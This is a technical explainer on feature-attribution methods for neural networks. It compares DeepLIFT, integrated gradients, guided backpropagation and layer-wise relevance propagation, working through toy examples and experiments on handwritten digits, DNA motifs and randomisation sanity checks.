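Sarpong and Commey show the same dependence on the reference for integrated gradients, using the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). A reference of (0, 0) gives each input an attribution of ½. A reference of (1, 0) gives x₁ an attribution of 0 and x₂ an attribution of 1, because only x₂ differs from the reference.

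Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits, they use a black background as the reference. For DNA, they use either the background letter frequencies or several shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the scores over the copies. A shuffled copy has the same letters in another order, so the scores depend less on the mix of letters and more on their arrangement.

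The documentation for the authors' software, Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, recommends a reference that keeps the properties that do not matter and scrambles those that do. On small colour photographs, using a blurred copy of the image as the reference made the outlines of objects stand out. A black reference gave more confusing results, possibly because the scores also reflected colour. The documentation suggests checking that the network's output for the reference makes sense, and describes finding the best reference as an open problem.

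### Real evidence that still scores zero

DeepLIFT has no backward gate, but it can miss evidence in other ways.

A ReLU can be off for both the input and the reference. Let y = ReLU(a − b), with a = 1, b = 2 and a reference of zero. The output is 0 in both cases, so Rescale gives both inputs a score of 0. Integrated gradients does the same, because the ReLU is never on along the path from the reference to the input. But b is evidence against a high output, because the output would be 1 if b were 0. RevealCancel gives 0.5 to a and −0.5 to b, which match the Shapley values.

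Shrikumar and colleagues consider Rescale's zero an advantage when small inputs to a unit are only noise. Many units in the early layers of a DNA network detect short patterns, and a unit that stays off has probably found none. RevealCancel could give scores to random letters that partly match a pattern and partly contradict it. They therefore also combine the two rules, using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected ones, which reduced noise in their DNA experiment. This combination can still miss counter-evidence at a convolutional unit that was off in both passes.

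In the minimum network, Rescale gave i₁ a score of 0 because its direct contribution of 3 cancelled its contribution through the ReLU. This hid evidence for a high output. If the output is −o instead, the same cancellation hides evidence against a high output. Setting i₁ to 0 would raise −o from −2 to 0, but Rescale scores i₁ at 0 and i₂ at −2. RevealCancel scores both at −1.

If a feature equals its reference, its Δx is 0, so DeepLIFT gives it a score of 0 whatever its multiplier. For example, a black pixel always scores 0 against a black reference, even if the network uses the dark area as evidence against a class. Integrated gradients and Shapley values also give the pixel 0 with the same reference, so only a different reference can give it a nonzero score.

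The 2017 paper uses the ordinary gradient to pass the signal back through a max-pooling layer, so only the largest input receives any of it. An input that was nearly as large scores 0 at that layer, although it would have set the output if the largest had been absent. The paper lists a better rule for such layers as an open question.

### Guided backpropagation inside the DeepLIFT software

The Kundaje Lab's DeepLIFT package can compute several kinds of scores, which the user chooses between with the `NonlinearMxtsMode` setting. The options include `RevealCancel`, `Rescale`, the DNA mixture, `Gradient` and `GuidedBackprop`. With `GuidedBackprop`, the package replaces DeepLIFT's multipliers with the values from guided backpropagation. A map made with the DeepLIFT software can therefore come from guided backpropagation, a method the DeepLIFT paper criticises.

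The package's contribution function multiplies the multipliers by the differences from reference. By the rules above, the minimum network at (3, 2) would give these scores:

| Setting | i₁ | i₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GuidedBackprop` | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| `Rescale` | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| `RevealCancel` | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The output rose by 2 but the first row totals 3, so that row cannot come from DeepLIFT. A correct total is weaker evidence that a row does come from DeepLIFT, because guided backpropagation can also produce one by chance.

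Captum's *DeepLift* supports only the Rescale rule, according to its documentation. Kundaje Lab reports the same limitation for DeepSHAP and for DeepExplain, the package by Ancona and colleagues. All three packages change how the software computes gradients, and RevealCancel is hard to implement that way. A study that reports "DeepLIFT" scores from one of these packages has therefore used Rescale, which gives (0, 2) for the minimum.

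## Erasing digits and finding DNA motifs: DeepLIFT's two tests

Shrikumar and colleagues presented DeepLIFT at the International Conference on Machine Learning in August 2017 with two experiments. One erased pixels to turn handwritten digits into other digits, and the other looked for short patterns that a network had learned to detect in DNA. In both, guided backpropagation made errors consistent with its loss of negative signals, although neither experiment established that this loss was the cause.

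### Turning an 8 into a 3

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in white on black, each 28 by 28 pixels. The network had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and a softmax, and it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. Shrikumar and colleagues then tested each attribution method in four steps:

1. Score every pixel for the original class, such as 8, and again for a target class, such as 3.
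2. Subtract the target score from the original score.
3. Erase the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image.
4. Measure how far the log-odds have moved from the original class towards the target.

The log-odds between two classes are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. After a softmax, this equals the difference between their logits, so the other eight digits don't affect it.

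Over 1,000 test images, DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule moved the log-odds furthest. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in some layers made the result worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, and using 10 integration steps instead of 5 made little difference. Shrikumar and colleagues conclude that saturation is probably uncommon on MNIST. The digit test is therefore weak evidence for comparing inputs with a reference, but better evidence for how RevealCancel divides credit between inputs that partly cancel.

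Guided backpropagation did poorly. The paper notes that it discards negative gradients, "perhaps explaining its poor performance at discriminating between classes". The ranking in steps 2 and 3 shows how this could happen. Suppose a white pixel with a value of 1 activates one hidden unit, which feeds the logits for 8 and 3:

| Weight to "8" | Weight to "3" | True shift towards "3" if erased | Difference in guided scores |
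|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | −3 | 2 | 0 |

The first pixel is evidence for 8 and against 3. Guided backpropagation keeps only the evidence for 8, so it ranks the pixel too low. The second pixel is evidence against both digits, but more strongly against 3. Erasing it would help turn the 8 into a 3, but guided backpropagation scores it 0 for both classes and never selects it.

Other explanations are possible. Nie and colleagues later found that guided backpropagation's maps barely change with the class, so subtracting one class's map from another's leaves little difference for ranking pixels. The DeepLIFT paper mentions multiplying guided backpropagation by the input only in the DNA experiment. If the digit experiment used the unmultiplied scores, some of the 157 erasures could also have gone to pixels that were already black, where erasing does nothing. Gradient × input and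 DeepLIFT give those pixels a score of 0.

The test also suited DeepLIFT in one respect, because erasing a pixel sets it to the value that DeepLIFT used as its reference. Integrated gradients and gradient × input had the same advantage, so this cannot explain RevealCancel's lead over them. The paper illustrates the test with the digit on which gradient × input or integrated gradients produced the largest shift from 8 to 6, so the example was not chosen to favor DeepLIFT.

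### Two motifs and three tasks

Cells control their genes partly through proteins that bind to short DNA patterns called motifs. The protein GATA1, for example, binds to motifs such as GATAA and GATTA. Researchers train networks to predict a biological measurement from DNA, then use attribution scores to find the motifs responsible.

In real DNA, nobody knows all the motifs that matter. The second experiment therefore used artificial sequences of 200 letters, with the letters A, C, G and T drawn at random in the proportions 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%. Shrikumar and colleagues inserted up to three copies each of motifs for GATA1 and another protein, TAL1, at random positions. They trained one network to answer three yes-or-no questions about each sequence:

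| Motifs in the sequence | Share of sequences | Joint task: both present? | GATA1 task: GATA1 present? | TAL1 task: TAL1 present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GATA1 only | 1/4 | No | Yes | No |
| TAL1 only | 1/4 | No | No | Yes |
| Neither | 1/4 | No | No | No |

(The paper numbers these tasks 1 to 3 in one place and 0 to 2 in another.)

All the methods used the background letter frequencies as their reference, so gradient × input and guided backpropagation multiplied by the difference from the reference instead of by the input. These two methods therefore differed only in the backward gate, which makes the DNA test a cleaner comparison than the digit test.

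For each sequence, the researchers found the five stretches of DNA that best matched each motif and added up the attribution scores within each stretch. They rated each match by how much more likely the stretch was to come from the motif than from the random background, on a logarithmic scale. A good method should give TAL1 matches high scores on the TAL1 task and low scores on the GATA1 task. Better matches should score higher. On the joint task, both motifs should score highly, especially when they occur together.

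### What guided backpropagation got wrong, and right

Guided backpropagation gave TAL1 matches positive scores on the GATA1 task, where TAL1 is irrelevant. On the joint task, it scored TAL1 about the same whether or not GATA1 was present, so its scores did not reflect the cooperation between the two motifs.

For a third measure, Shrikumar and colleagues looked at sequences that contained both motifs and counted a strong TAL1 match as missed if its total score on the joint task was zero or negative. Guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT with RevealCancel missed none. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale occasionally missed a strong match. Using RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer corrected this.

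Blocked negative paths could account for all three results, but the paper does not test this. Suppose TAL1 affects the GATA1 output through two hidden units, with weights of +2 and −2. The effects cancel, as they should for an irrelevant motif. The backward gate removes the −2, which leaves the irrelevant motif with a score of +2. On the joint task, the same bias towards positive scores would prevent misses, because motifs that matter would rarely get negative scores.

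The minimum of two inputs offers a possible explanation for the missed cooperation. Let g and t be the strengths of the GATA1 and TAL1 matches, and suppose the joint output is t − ReLU(t − g), which equals the smaller of the two. The table gives the score of t, with each method multiplied by the input where needed:

| g | t | Output | Guided backpropagation × input | Gradient × input | RevealCancel |
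|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As before, the backward gate blocks the path that cancels the direct effect, so guided backpropagation assigns TAL1 the same attribution in both rows, even though TAL1 has no effect without GATA1.

Scores from both gradient × input and guided backpropagation also jumped once a match reached a strength of about 7, then hardly distinguished good matches from better ones. Shrikumar and colleagues attribute this to the sudden changes in a ReLU's gradient, as with ReLU(x − 10) in the earlier example. Weak matches such as CAGTTG, which occurred by chance in one sequence and differs by one letter from the TAL1 pattern CAGATG, could receive far too much credit. The backward gate cannot be responsible for these problems, because gradient × input does not have one.

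RevealCancel's scores fell into tiers because it splits the credit among TAL1 motifs when a sequence contains several. A low score can therefore mean that the sequence contains other copies of the motif rather than that the network makes little use of it.

In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues had tried a simpler version of the test. The network had to recognise sequences that contained both GATA and CAGATG and reject those with only one. In the example they show, DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, while gradient × input missed GATA.

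### A minus sign depends on the output

In the DNA experiment, each task had its own yes-or-no output, so a negative score on the TAL1 task meant evidence against TAL1. The meaning of a negative score is less obvious with a softmax, where raising one class's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and both logits are 0 without a certain feature. The feature adds 1 to A's logit and 3 to B's. The probability of A is

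p(A) = e^A / (e^A + e^B) = 1 / (1 + e^(B − A)),

where A and B in the exponents stand for the logits. Only the difference between the logits matters. The feature's contribution to A therefore depends on which output we explain:

| Output explained | Without the feature | With the feature | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Probability of A | 0.50 | 0.12 | −0.38 |

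The feature is evidence for A in the first row and against A in the other two, yet all three scores are correct. The digit experiment avoided this ambiguity by using the difference between two classes both to rank pixels and to measure the result.

Genomics has the same ambiguity. *DARDN*, a study of DNA sites that bind the protein CTCF, used a network with one logit for "constitutive" sites and another for sites gained in cancer. A positive DeepLIFT score favours the class whose logit is being explained. *DARDN* explained the second logit to find motifs associated with cancer, so its positive scores favour gained sites.

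Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argue that researchers often confuse explanations of logits with explanations of probabilities. They point out that PyTorch classifiers usually leave out the softmax, so software can explain the logit even when a method's designers meant to explain the probability.

Shrikumar and colleagues had a good reason to prefer logits: scores for probabilities are hard to compare across inputs. Suppose the output is the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂, which squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. With a reference of zero, the output starts at 0.5. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, the output rises almost to 1 and x₁ gets a contribution of 0.5. If both are 100, the output is still almost 1, so each gets only 0.25, even though x₁ now adds 100 to the logit instead of 50.

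Their compromise, the mean subtraction described earlier, gives the feature in the two-class example −1 for A and +1 for B. The subtraction is valid because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax. With two classes, the result always has the same sign as the difference between the logits.

### When the mean is the wrong comparison

With more classes, the plain mean can give the wrong sign. *ECSEL* (2026) shows that a small proportional increase in a feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's logit exceeds the probability-weighted average of its effects on all the classes' logits. DeepLIFT's correction gives every class the same weight, including classes to which the network assigns almost no probability.

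With a third class, C, the example's logits without the feature are 0 for A, 0 for B and −5 for C, so C is very unlikely. The feature adds 1 to A, 3 to B and −4 to C. These contributions have a mean of 0, so subtracting the mean leaves A's score at +1. But A's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.12, because B gains more than A and C was already too unlikely for its drop to make much difference.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, prove a general theorem about such features, which they call weak positive contributors. Let c(y) be a feature's contribution to the logit of class y. The feature is a weak positive contributor to y if

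1 < e^c(y) < the average of e^c(k) over all other classes k,

where the average weights each class by its probability without the feature, given that the answer is not y. The first inequality means that the feature raises y's logit. The theorem states that it nevertheless lowers y's probability.

In the proof, adding the feature multiplies the exponential of y's logit by e^c(y). If the exponentials of the other classes grow by a larger factor on average, y's share of the total shrinks. In the three-class example, A's exponential grows by a factor of 2.7 and the others' by about 20 on average. The result assumes that a feature can be cleanly absent, but it does not depend on any attribution method. A negative score on part of the correct object can therefore be accurate.

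In integrated gradients maps of handwritten digits shown by Cai and colleagues, pixels with negative scores picked out a "1" inside a "7" and a "4" inside a "9". When the researchers erased the highest-scoring pixels from MNIST images and trained a new network on what remained, it still reached 97% accuracy, compared with 79% after random erasure. They think this is because the remaining negative pixels carried useful information. A test that removes only the highest-scoring pixels can therefore make a signed method look bad because the method correctly separates evidence for a class from evidence against it.

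Wang and Wang propose subtracting the other classes' scores, weighted in proportion to their probabilities, from the target class's score. For many methods, explaining the softmax probability gives the same map, up to a positive constant factor. They also describe a "mean contrast", which subtracts the unweighted average of the other classes' scores. For a linear score, this equals DeepLIFT's correction multiplied by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of classes, so the two have the same sign.

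Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments. They tested nine networks on photographs changed slightly in the directions given by each kind of gradient map. Changes based on the original or mean-contrast maps raised the class's logit, while changes based on the probability-weighted maps raised its probability and the networks' accuracy. On photographs of 200 bird species, the mean-contrast maps looked almost identical to the original ones.

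Another experiment tested whether negative scores mark evidence against a class. Eriksson and colleagues selected bird photographs for which the network's second most likely class had a probability above 10%. On average, that class held 29% of the top two classes' combined probability. They kept the regions with negative scores for the second class and blurred everything else, which should have lowered its share. The share rose to 39% with gradient × input at a hidden layer, applied to the logit, but fell to 21% with the probability-weighted version.

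Blurring removes information and may push the two classes towards equal shares, which could explain part of the rise. The probability-weighted scores still lowered the share. The experiments did not include DeepLIFT, but they give little reason to expect its mean subtraction to work well with hundreds of classes.

### Negative scores that found repressors

Biologists have since used DeepLIFT's negative scores to look for repressor motifs, DNA patterns that reduce gene activity or make the surrounding DNA less accessible. In *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026), Liu, Jessa and colleagues studied 817,740 cells from 12 fetal organs. Their co-author Anshul Kundaje had helped develop DeepLIFT.

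They trained networks to predict from a DNA sequence how accessible the DNA would be in a given cell type. After quality checks, they kept models for 189 cell types. DeepLIFT scored every letter for its contribution to the predicted accessibility, and other software grouped stretches with strong scores into motifs. Since the output was an amount and not one of several competing classes, a negative score meant that a letter lowered the predicted accessibility relative to the reference.

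Only 15 of the 508 motifs had negative scores, but they were common. Accessible regions contained two to five instances each, and in several organs negative motifs made up more than a third of all instances. Many matched known repressor proteins, including the ZEB and SNAIL families, while others matched no known motif. For the proteins NFY and YY1, the researchers found some motifs that increased accessibility and others that reduced it.

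Liu and colleagues checked the signs in two ways. First, they altered 1,000 instances of each selected motif on the computer. Removing positive motifs lowered the predicted accessibility, and removing negative ones raised it slightly. This check is limited because it used the same models and relied on DeepLIFT to choose neutral replacement letters.

The second check used independent data on genetic variants that raise or lower gene activity in adult tissues. If negative motifs hold activity down, variants that disrupt them should tend to raise it. Variants in negative motifs were more likely than expected to raise gene activity, while those in positive motifs were more likely to lower it. But only a small fraction of the known variants fell within the motifs, and the researchers say their predictions about individual variants still need laboratory tests.

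Laboratory evidence comes from an earlier fruit fly study, *Cell-type-directed design of synthetic enhancers* (Taskiran, Spanier and colleagues, 2023). Enhancers are stretches of DNA that switch on genes in particular cells. The researchers scored the DNA letters with DeepExplainer, the software for DeepSHAP. Random DNA sequences contained short repressor sites by chance, and these had negative scores for the target cell type. When a computer search mutated the sequences one letter at a time to raise the network's prediction, it tended to destroy these sites first.

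The researchers then took six working enhancers and added repressor sites between the activator sites, which they left intact. They chose mutations that created repressor sites and lowered the network's prediction. In living flies, all six enhancers lost their activity completely.

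## Positive-only relevance rules and the test that DeepLIFT passed

DeepLIFT keeps negative contributions, but several widely used methods, most of them forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), deliberately leave them out. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found in *When Explanations Lie* that these methods give almost the same map for every class, while DeepLIFT does not. An experiment on DeepLIFT suggests that negative values help only if they can mix with positive ones as the method propagates them back toward the input.

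### Sharing out the class score

Sebastian Bach and colleagues proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. LRP divides the value of the chosen logit among the units of the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer down to the inputs. Each unit's share is called its relevance. Under the basic rule, a unit passes relevance to its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its pre-activation, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from any share that goes to biases. In a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, this rule gives the same scores as gradient × input.

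The z+ rule counts only positive contributions. If unit i has the activation xᵢ and feeds unit j through the weight wᵢⱼ, its relevance is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [(xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (xₖwₖⱼ)⁺] × Rⱼ,

where (…)⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation both use this rule. It is also a special case of LRP's αβ-rule, which shares out α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives the z+ rule.

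For y = 2a − 3b with a = 4 and b = 1, the output is 5 and the rules give these scores:

| Rule | a | b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| αβ-rule with α = 2, β = 1 | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| z+ rule | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The z+ rule omits b's contribution but lowers a's score from 8 to 5, so the scores still add up to the correct total. Checking the total therefore cannot reveal the missing evidence.

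Excitation Backpropagation treats the backward pass as a random walk from the output to the inputs, so its scores are probabilities and cannot be negative. Deep Taylor Decomposition assumes that a unit's relevance equals its activation, which a ReLU keeps at zero or above. It then approximates the activation near a point where the activation is zero, and the terms of the approximation become the scores of the unit's inputs. According to Sixt and colleagues, positive relevance is meant to correspond to positive evidence for the prediction.

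Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, object that relevance equals activation only at the last layer. To check whether the approximation is at fault, they prove that including all its higher-order terms leads to the same rules.

### Nearly identical maps for different classes

Gu and colleagues applied LRP to three ImageNet classifiers, with the z+ rule in every layer above the first. They made four maps per photograph, one for each of the three most likely classes and a fourth for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical and showed whatever object was in the foreground.

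Sixt and colleagues argue that the maps fail to change with the selected class because negative values are missing. They reject an earlier explanation, which blamed the ReLUs and max-pooling switches. Both depend only on the image, so on that account the same units receive relevance whichever class the user selects. But basic LRP uses the same ReLUs and switches, and its maps do change with the class.

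Positive-only LRP did best in the CLEVR-XAI test, but that test could not detect a failure of class sensitivity.

### Why the last layers change only the scale

For a fixed image, the z+ rule multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other. The matrix is then

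| | From upper unit 1 | From upper unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **To lower unit 1** | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **To lower unit 2** | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Let one class start with all its relevance on the first unit, and another with all of it on the second:

| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| 4 | (0.506, 0.494) | (0.494, 0.506) |
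| 8 | (0.5001, 0.4999) | (0.4999, 0.5001) |

With only positive shares, every layer mixes the two units and nothing can undo the mixing. Each layer therefore cuts the difference between the classes to a third.

After many layers, the product of the matrices is close to a matrix whose entries are all ½. This matrix has rank one, so its columns all point in the same direction. It turns (3, 1) into (2, 2) and (0, 8) into (4, 4). Software usually rescales a map before drawing it, so these two would look the same. The layers above can still reverse the sign, since (1, −3) becomes (−1, −1), but they cannot change the pattern.

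Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices generally approaches rank one. The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to have a limit, and it excludes limits in which a column is zero or two columns are at right angles. Two columns are at right angles when two upper units draw on separate lower units, so their relevance never mixes. For example, a convolution whose filters cover a single position keeps the relevance of different positions separate. Overlapping filters mix neighbouring positions, though more slowly than a fully connected layer.

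The theorem concerns infinitely long products, and real networks are finite. But in simulations with matrices the size of VGG-16's layers, products of positive matrices converged to a single direction, to within rounding error, after seven multiplications.

Negative entries can keep the classes apart, but they don't guarantee it. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 1). These results are at right angles, like the starting vectors, and remain so however many times the matrix is applied. In contrast, applying the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) four times turns (1, 0) into (41, −40) and (0, 1) into (−40, 41), which is almost the same picture with its signs reversed.

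### Randomising the network

Another way to test whether a map depends on the later layers is to replace their trained weights with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomized a network in stages, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. A map that stays the same throughout cannot be explaining what the network learned. They used 17 stages for Inception V3 and also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

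A second test compared the maps from a network trained on randomly assigned labels, which it could only memorise, with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

The researchers found that some methods produced maps that hardly depended on the model or the training data, and compared these maps to the output of an edge detector. In one example, a network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for one with entirely random weights.

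### Three tests on three networks

Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They had trained the small network on CIFAR-10 and used ImageNet versions of the other two. They took 200 validation images and ran three tests:

1. **Another class.** They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen logit.
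2. **Random weights.** They repeated the test by Adebayo and colleagues, from the last layer to the first.
3. **Random relevance.** They replaced the relevance at a high layer with two random vectors, passed both down, and measured the angle between the results at each layer. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two point in the same direction.

For the first two tests, they measured image similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images and equals 1 if the images are identical.

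For the z+ rule and most other modified rules, the maps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The same two groups appeared when the weights were random, and the first group's maps remained similar even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers.

In the third test, the random vectors reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 under every method except basic LRP and DeepLIFT. Even the small network was deep enough for this, and its median similarity under the z+ rule was above 0.999999.

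DeepLIFT was the only modified rule to pass. Sixt and colleagues count basic LRP as a gradient method because it is equivalent to gradient × input. Passing shows that DeepLIFT's maps depend on the last layers, as a correct explanation's must, but it does not show that the scores are right.

### Separating the signs inside DeepLIFT

Why DeepLIFT passed is clearer from a version that Sixt and colleagues altered to make it fail. At a linear layer, DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each feed the other. The positive relevance of a lower unit is the sum of two terms:

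- positive relevance from above, multiplied by the positive weights
- negative relevance from above, multiplied by the negative weights

The second term is positive because it is the product of two negative numbers. In the earlier example with the output u₁ − u₂, the unit h has a weight of 2 to u₁ and −3 to u₂. The two terms are 2 × 1 = 2 and −3 × (−1) = 3, which add up to the correct score of 5. Deleting the second term leaves 2, the score that guided backpropagation gave.

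The altered version used only positive weights for the positive relevance and only negative weights for the negative relevance, so the two streams could not affect each other. The positive stream is a product of non-negative matrices, as under the z+ rule. The negative stream is a product of matrices with no positive entries, and the product of any two such matrices is non-negative. By the theorem, both streams should therefore approach rank one, and the tests confirmed this. This version was among the fastest methods to converge, although rounding problems spoiled its results in the lowest layers of ResNet-50.

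The altered version's failure is the best evidence that DeepLIFT passed because of how it treats signs. The two versions differ only in this respect, so the reference input and the rules for ReLUs cannot explain why only the original passed. The failure also means that a method can keep negative relevance throughout the backward pass and still fail the test.

Mixing the signs is not always enough either, as the third test showed:

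| Method | Negative values | Did the random vectors align? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP | Kept | No |
| DeepLIFT | Kept, and mixed with positive ones | No |
| DeepLIFT, altered | Kept, but separate | Yes |
| z+ rule | Left out | Yes |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | Kept, with half the weight of positive ones | Yes |
| αβ-rule, α = 5, β = 4 | Kept, with four fifths of the weight | Less strongly on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
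| PatternNet | Kept | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvnet, RectGrad | Removed at ReLUs | Yes |

The most common signed setting of the αβ-rule is α = 2 and β = 1, but its negative values are too weak to prevent alignment. Larger α and β work better but make the maps noisy.

PatternNet, from Kindermans and colleagues, aligns for another reason. It replaces the weights with directions estimated from data, and these directions tend to resemble one another. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that this might even be desirable, since PatternNet's purpose is to find a single pattern.

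### Guided backpropagation fails by another route

The theorem does not apply to guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. Their matrices are the network's own weights, which can be negative, and the backward gate makes the backward pass nonlinear. If the pass were linear, flipping the sign of the starting signal would flip the sign of the map, but it did not for the four-input network. The pass therefore cannot be a product of matrices that approaches rank one.

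For guided backpropagation, Sixt and colleagues refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues, in which the gate's positive weights reproduce much the same partial copy of the image for every class. The z+ rule also gives nearly the same map for every class, but through repeated averaging rather than clipping.

The team also found that a bug in the code Adebayo and colleagues had used kept guided backpropagation's maps identical even when the randomisation reached the early layers. In the corrected results, the maps depend on the early layers but still not on the last one. This agrees with the finding by Nie and colleagues that a random first layer blurs the map. The bug may also have affected the X-ray comparison, in which every layer was random.

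### Contrastive and composite rules

Gu and colleagues tried to make LRP's maps specific to the target class again. Their contrastive LRP makes one map for the target class, such as "zebra", and another for "not zebra", then subtracts the second from the first and sets negative results to zero. To represent "not zebra", it either shares the zebra score equally among all the other classes or reverses the signs of the weights leading to the zebra logit. They report that it did better than LRP at finding objects and on a test that removes parts of the image.

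Sixt and colleagues reply that subtraction does not remove the cause of the problem. In the two-unit example, averaging shrinks the difference between the classes from (1, −1) at the top to about (0.012, −0.012) after four layers, and subtraction recovers only what remains. In VGG-16, the z+ maps of one photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost the same, so subtracting one from the other leaves very little, though rescaling can make it look substantial. The last step of contrastive LRP also removes the pixels that favour "not zebra", so the method still discards the evidence against the class.

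A contrastive version of Excitation Backpropagation subtracts earlier, at the final fully connected layer. This introduces negative values and makes the maps more sensitive to the class. According to Sixt and colleagues, the effect would disappear if there were more fully connected layers below that one.

Composite rules use basic LRP in the fully connected layers, where relevance mixes fastest, and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomising the weights changes the resulting maps, but mostly in how bright each region is, because the fully connected layers can determine which region is highlighted but not which details within it. The composite rule does not solve the problem on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. Its last convolutional layers work on a seven-by-seven grid, so a few three-by-three filters are enough to mix relevance across the whole image.

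*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026), a newer approach, keeps both signs in the network itself. It splits a trained ReLU network into two streams whose difference equals the original output. Both streams have only non-negative weights, but the original negative weights carry values from one stream to the other, as in DeepLIFT's linear rule. The paper adapts LRP to this split network and compares attribution methods on photographs with outlined objects, using VGG-16. For placing the map on the right object, its version of LRP scored 0.59, DeepLIFT 0.55, guided backpropagation 0.63 and a random map 0.43.

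Guided backpropagation had an advantage because the researchers chose the layer where it worked best. They also took absolute values of the DeepLIFT scores, so the scores' signs had no effect in this test, as in CLEVR-XAI.

### The dispute over randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), most of whom had helped to develop LRP, gave the strongest reply in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the class's probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on this test, although guided backpropagation and LRP do worse on randomisation tests.

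They give two reasons for the conflict. The first is that noise scores well. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance between patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that produced random maps would pass easily. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may come from this.

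The second reason is that random upper layers do not erase everything the lower layers computed. If the trained lower layers ignore a patch of water, the whole network ignores it, whatever the upper layers do. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. A theorem in the paper covers two equally large groups of units with random weights, where one group's activations are at least ten times as large as the other's. If the stronger group's total is positive, the weaker group's total has only about a 3% chance of exceeding it. Networks with skip connections preserve even more, because part of the signal bypasses the random weights. In ResNet-34, randomising one layer left the logits strongly correlated with their old values, so a good map should not have changed much either.

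These arguments are convincing against ranking methods by how much their maps change, but are weaker against the other two tests by Sixt and colleagues, which do not change the trained weights. Noise may explain why gradient maps for two classes look different, but not why z+ maps for two classes look the same. The classifier cannot be the only cause of that similarity, contrary to what Arras and colleagues would argue, because the altered version of DeepLIFT failed where the original passed when both were applied to the same networks.

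The blurring test, like the earlier test that erased the highest-scoring pixels, checks only the evidence for the class, so a method can discard all evidence against the class without lowering its score.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the map, but they want the test used only to check whether there is an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Adebayo and colleagues had described their own work as a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

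### The choice of task, noise and signs

The result can also depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built images containing several objects and trained one network to recognise the digit and another the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network was trained to recognise and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. This shows that its maps can differ between networks, but not that they can differ between classes within one network.

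Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, measured how much noise affects the test. They averaged each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing it, and randomised the network from the bottom up. Gradient methods then did worse, while the results for guided backpropagation and the z+ rule hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so this noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

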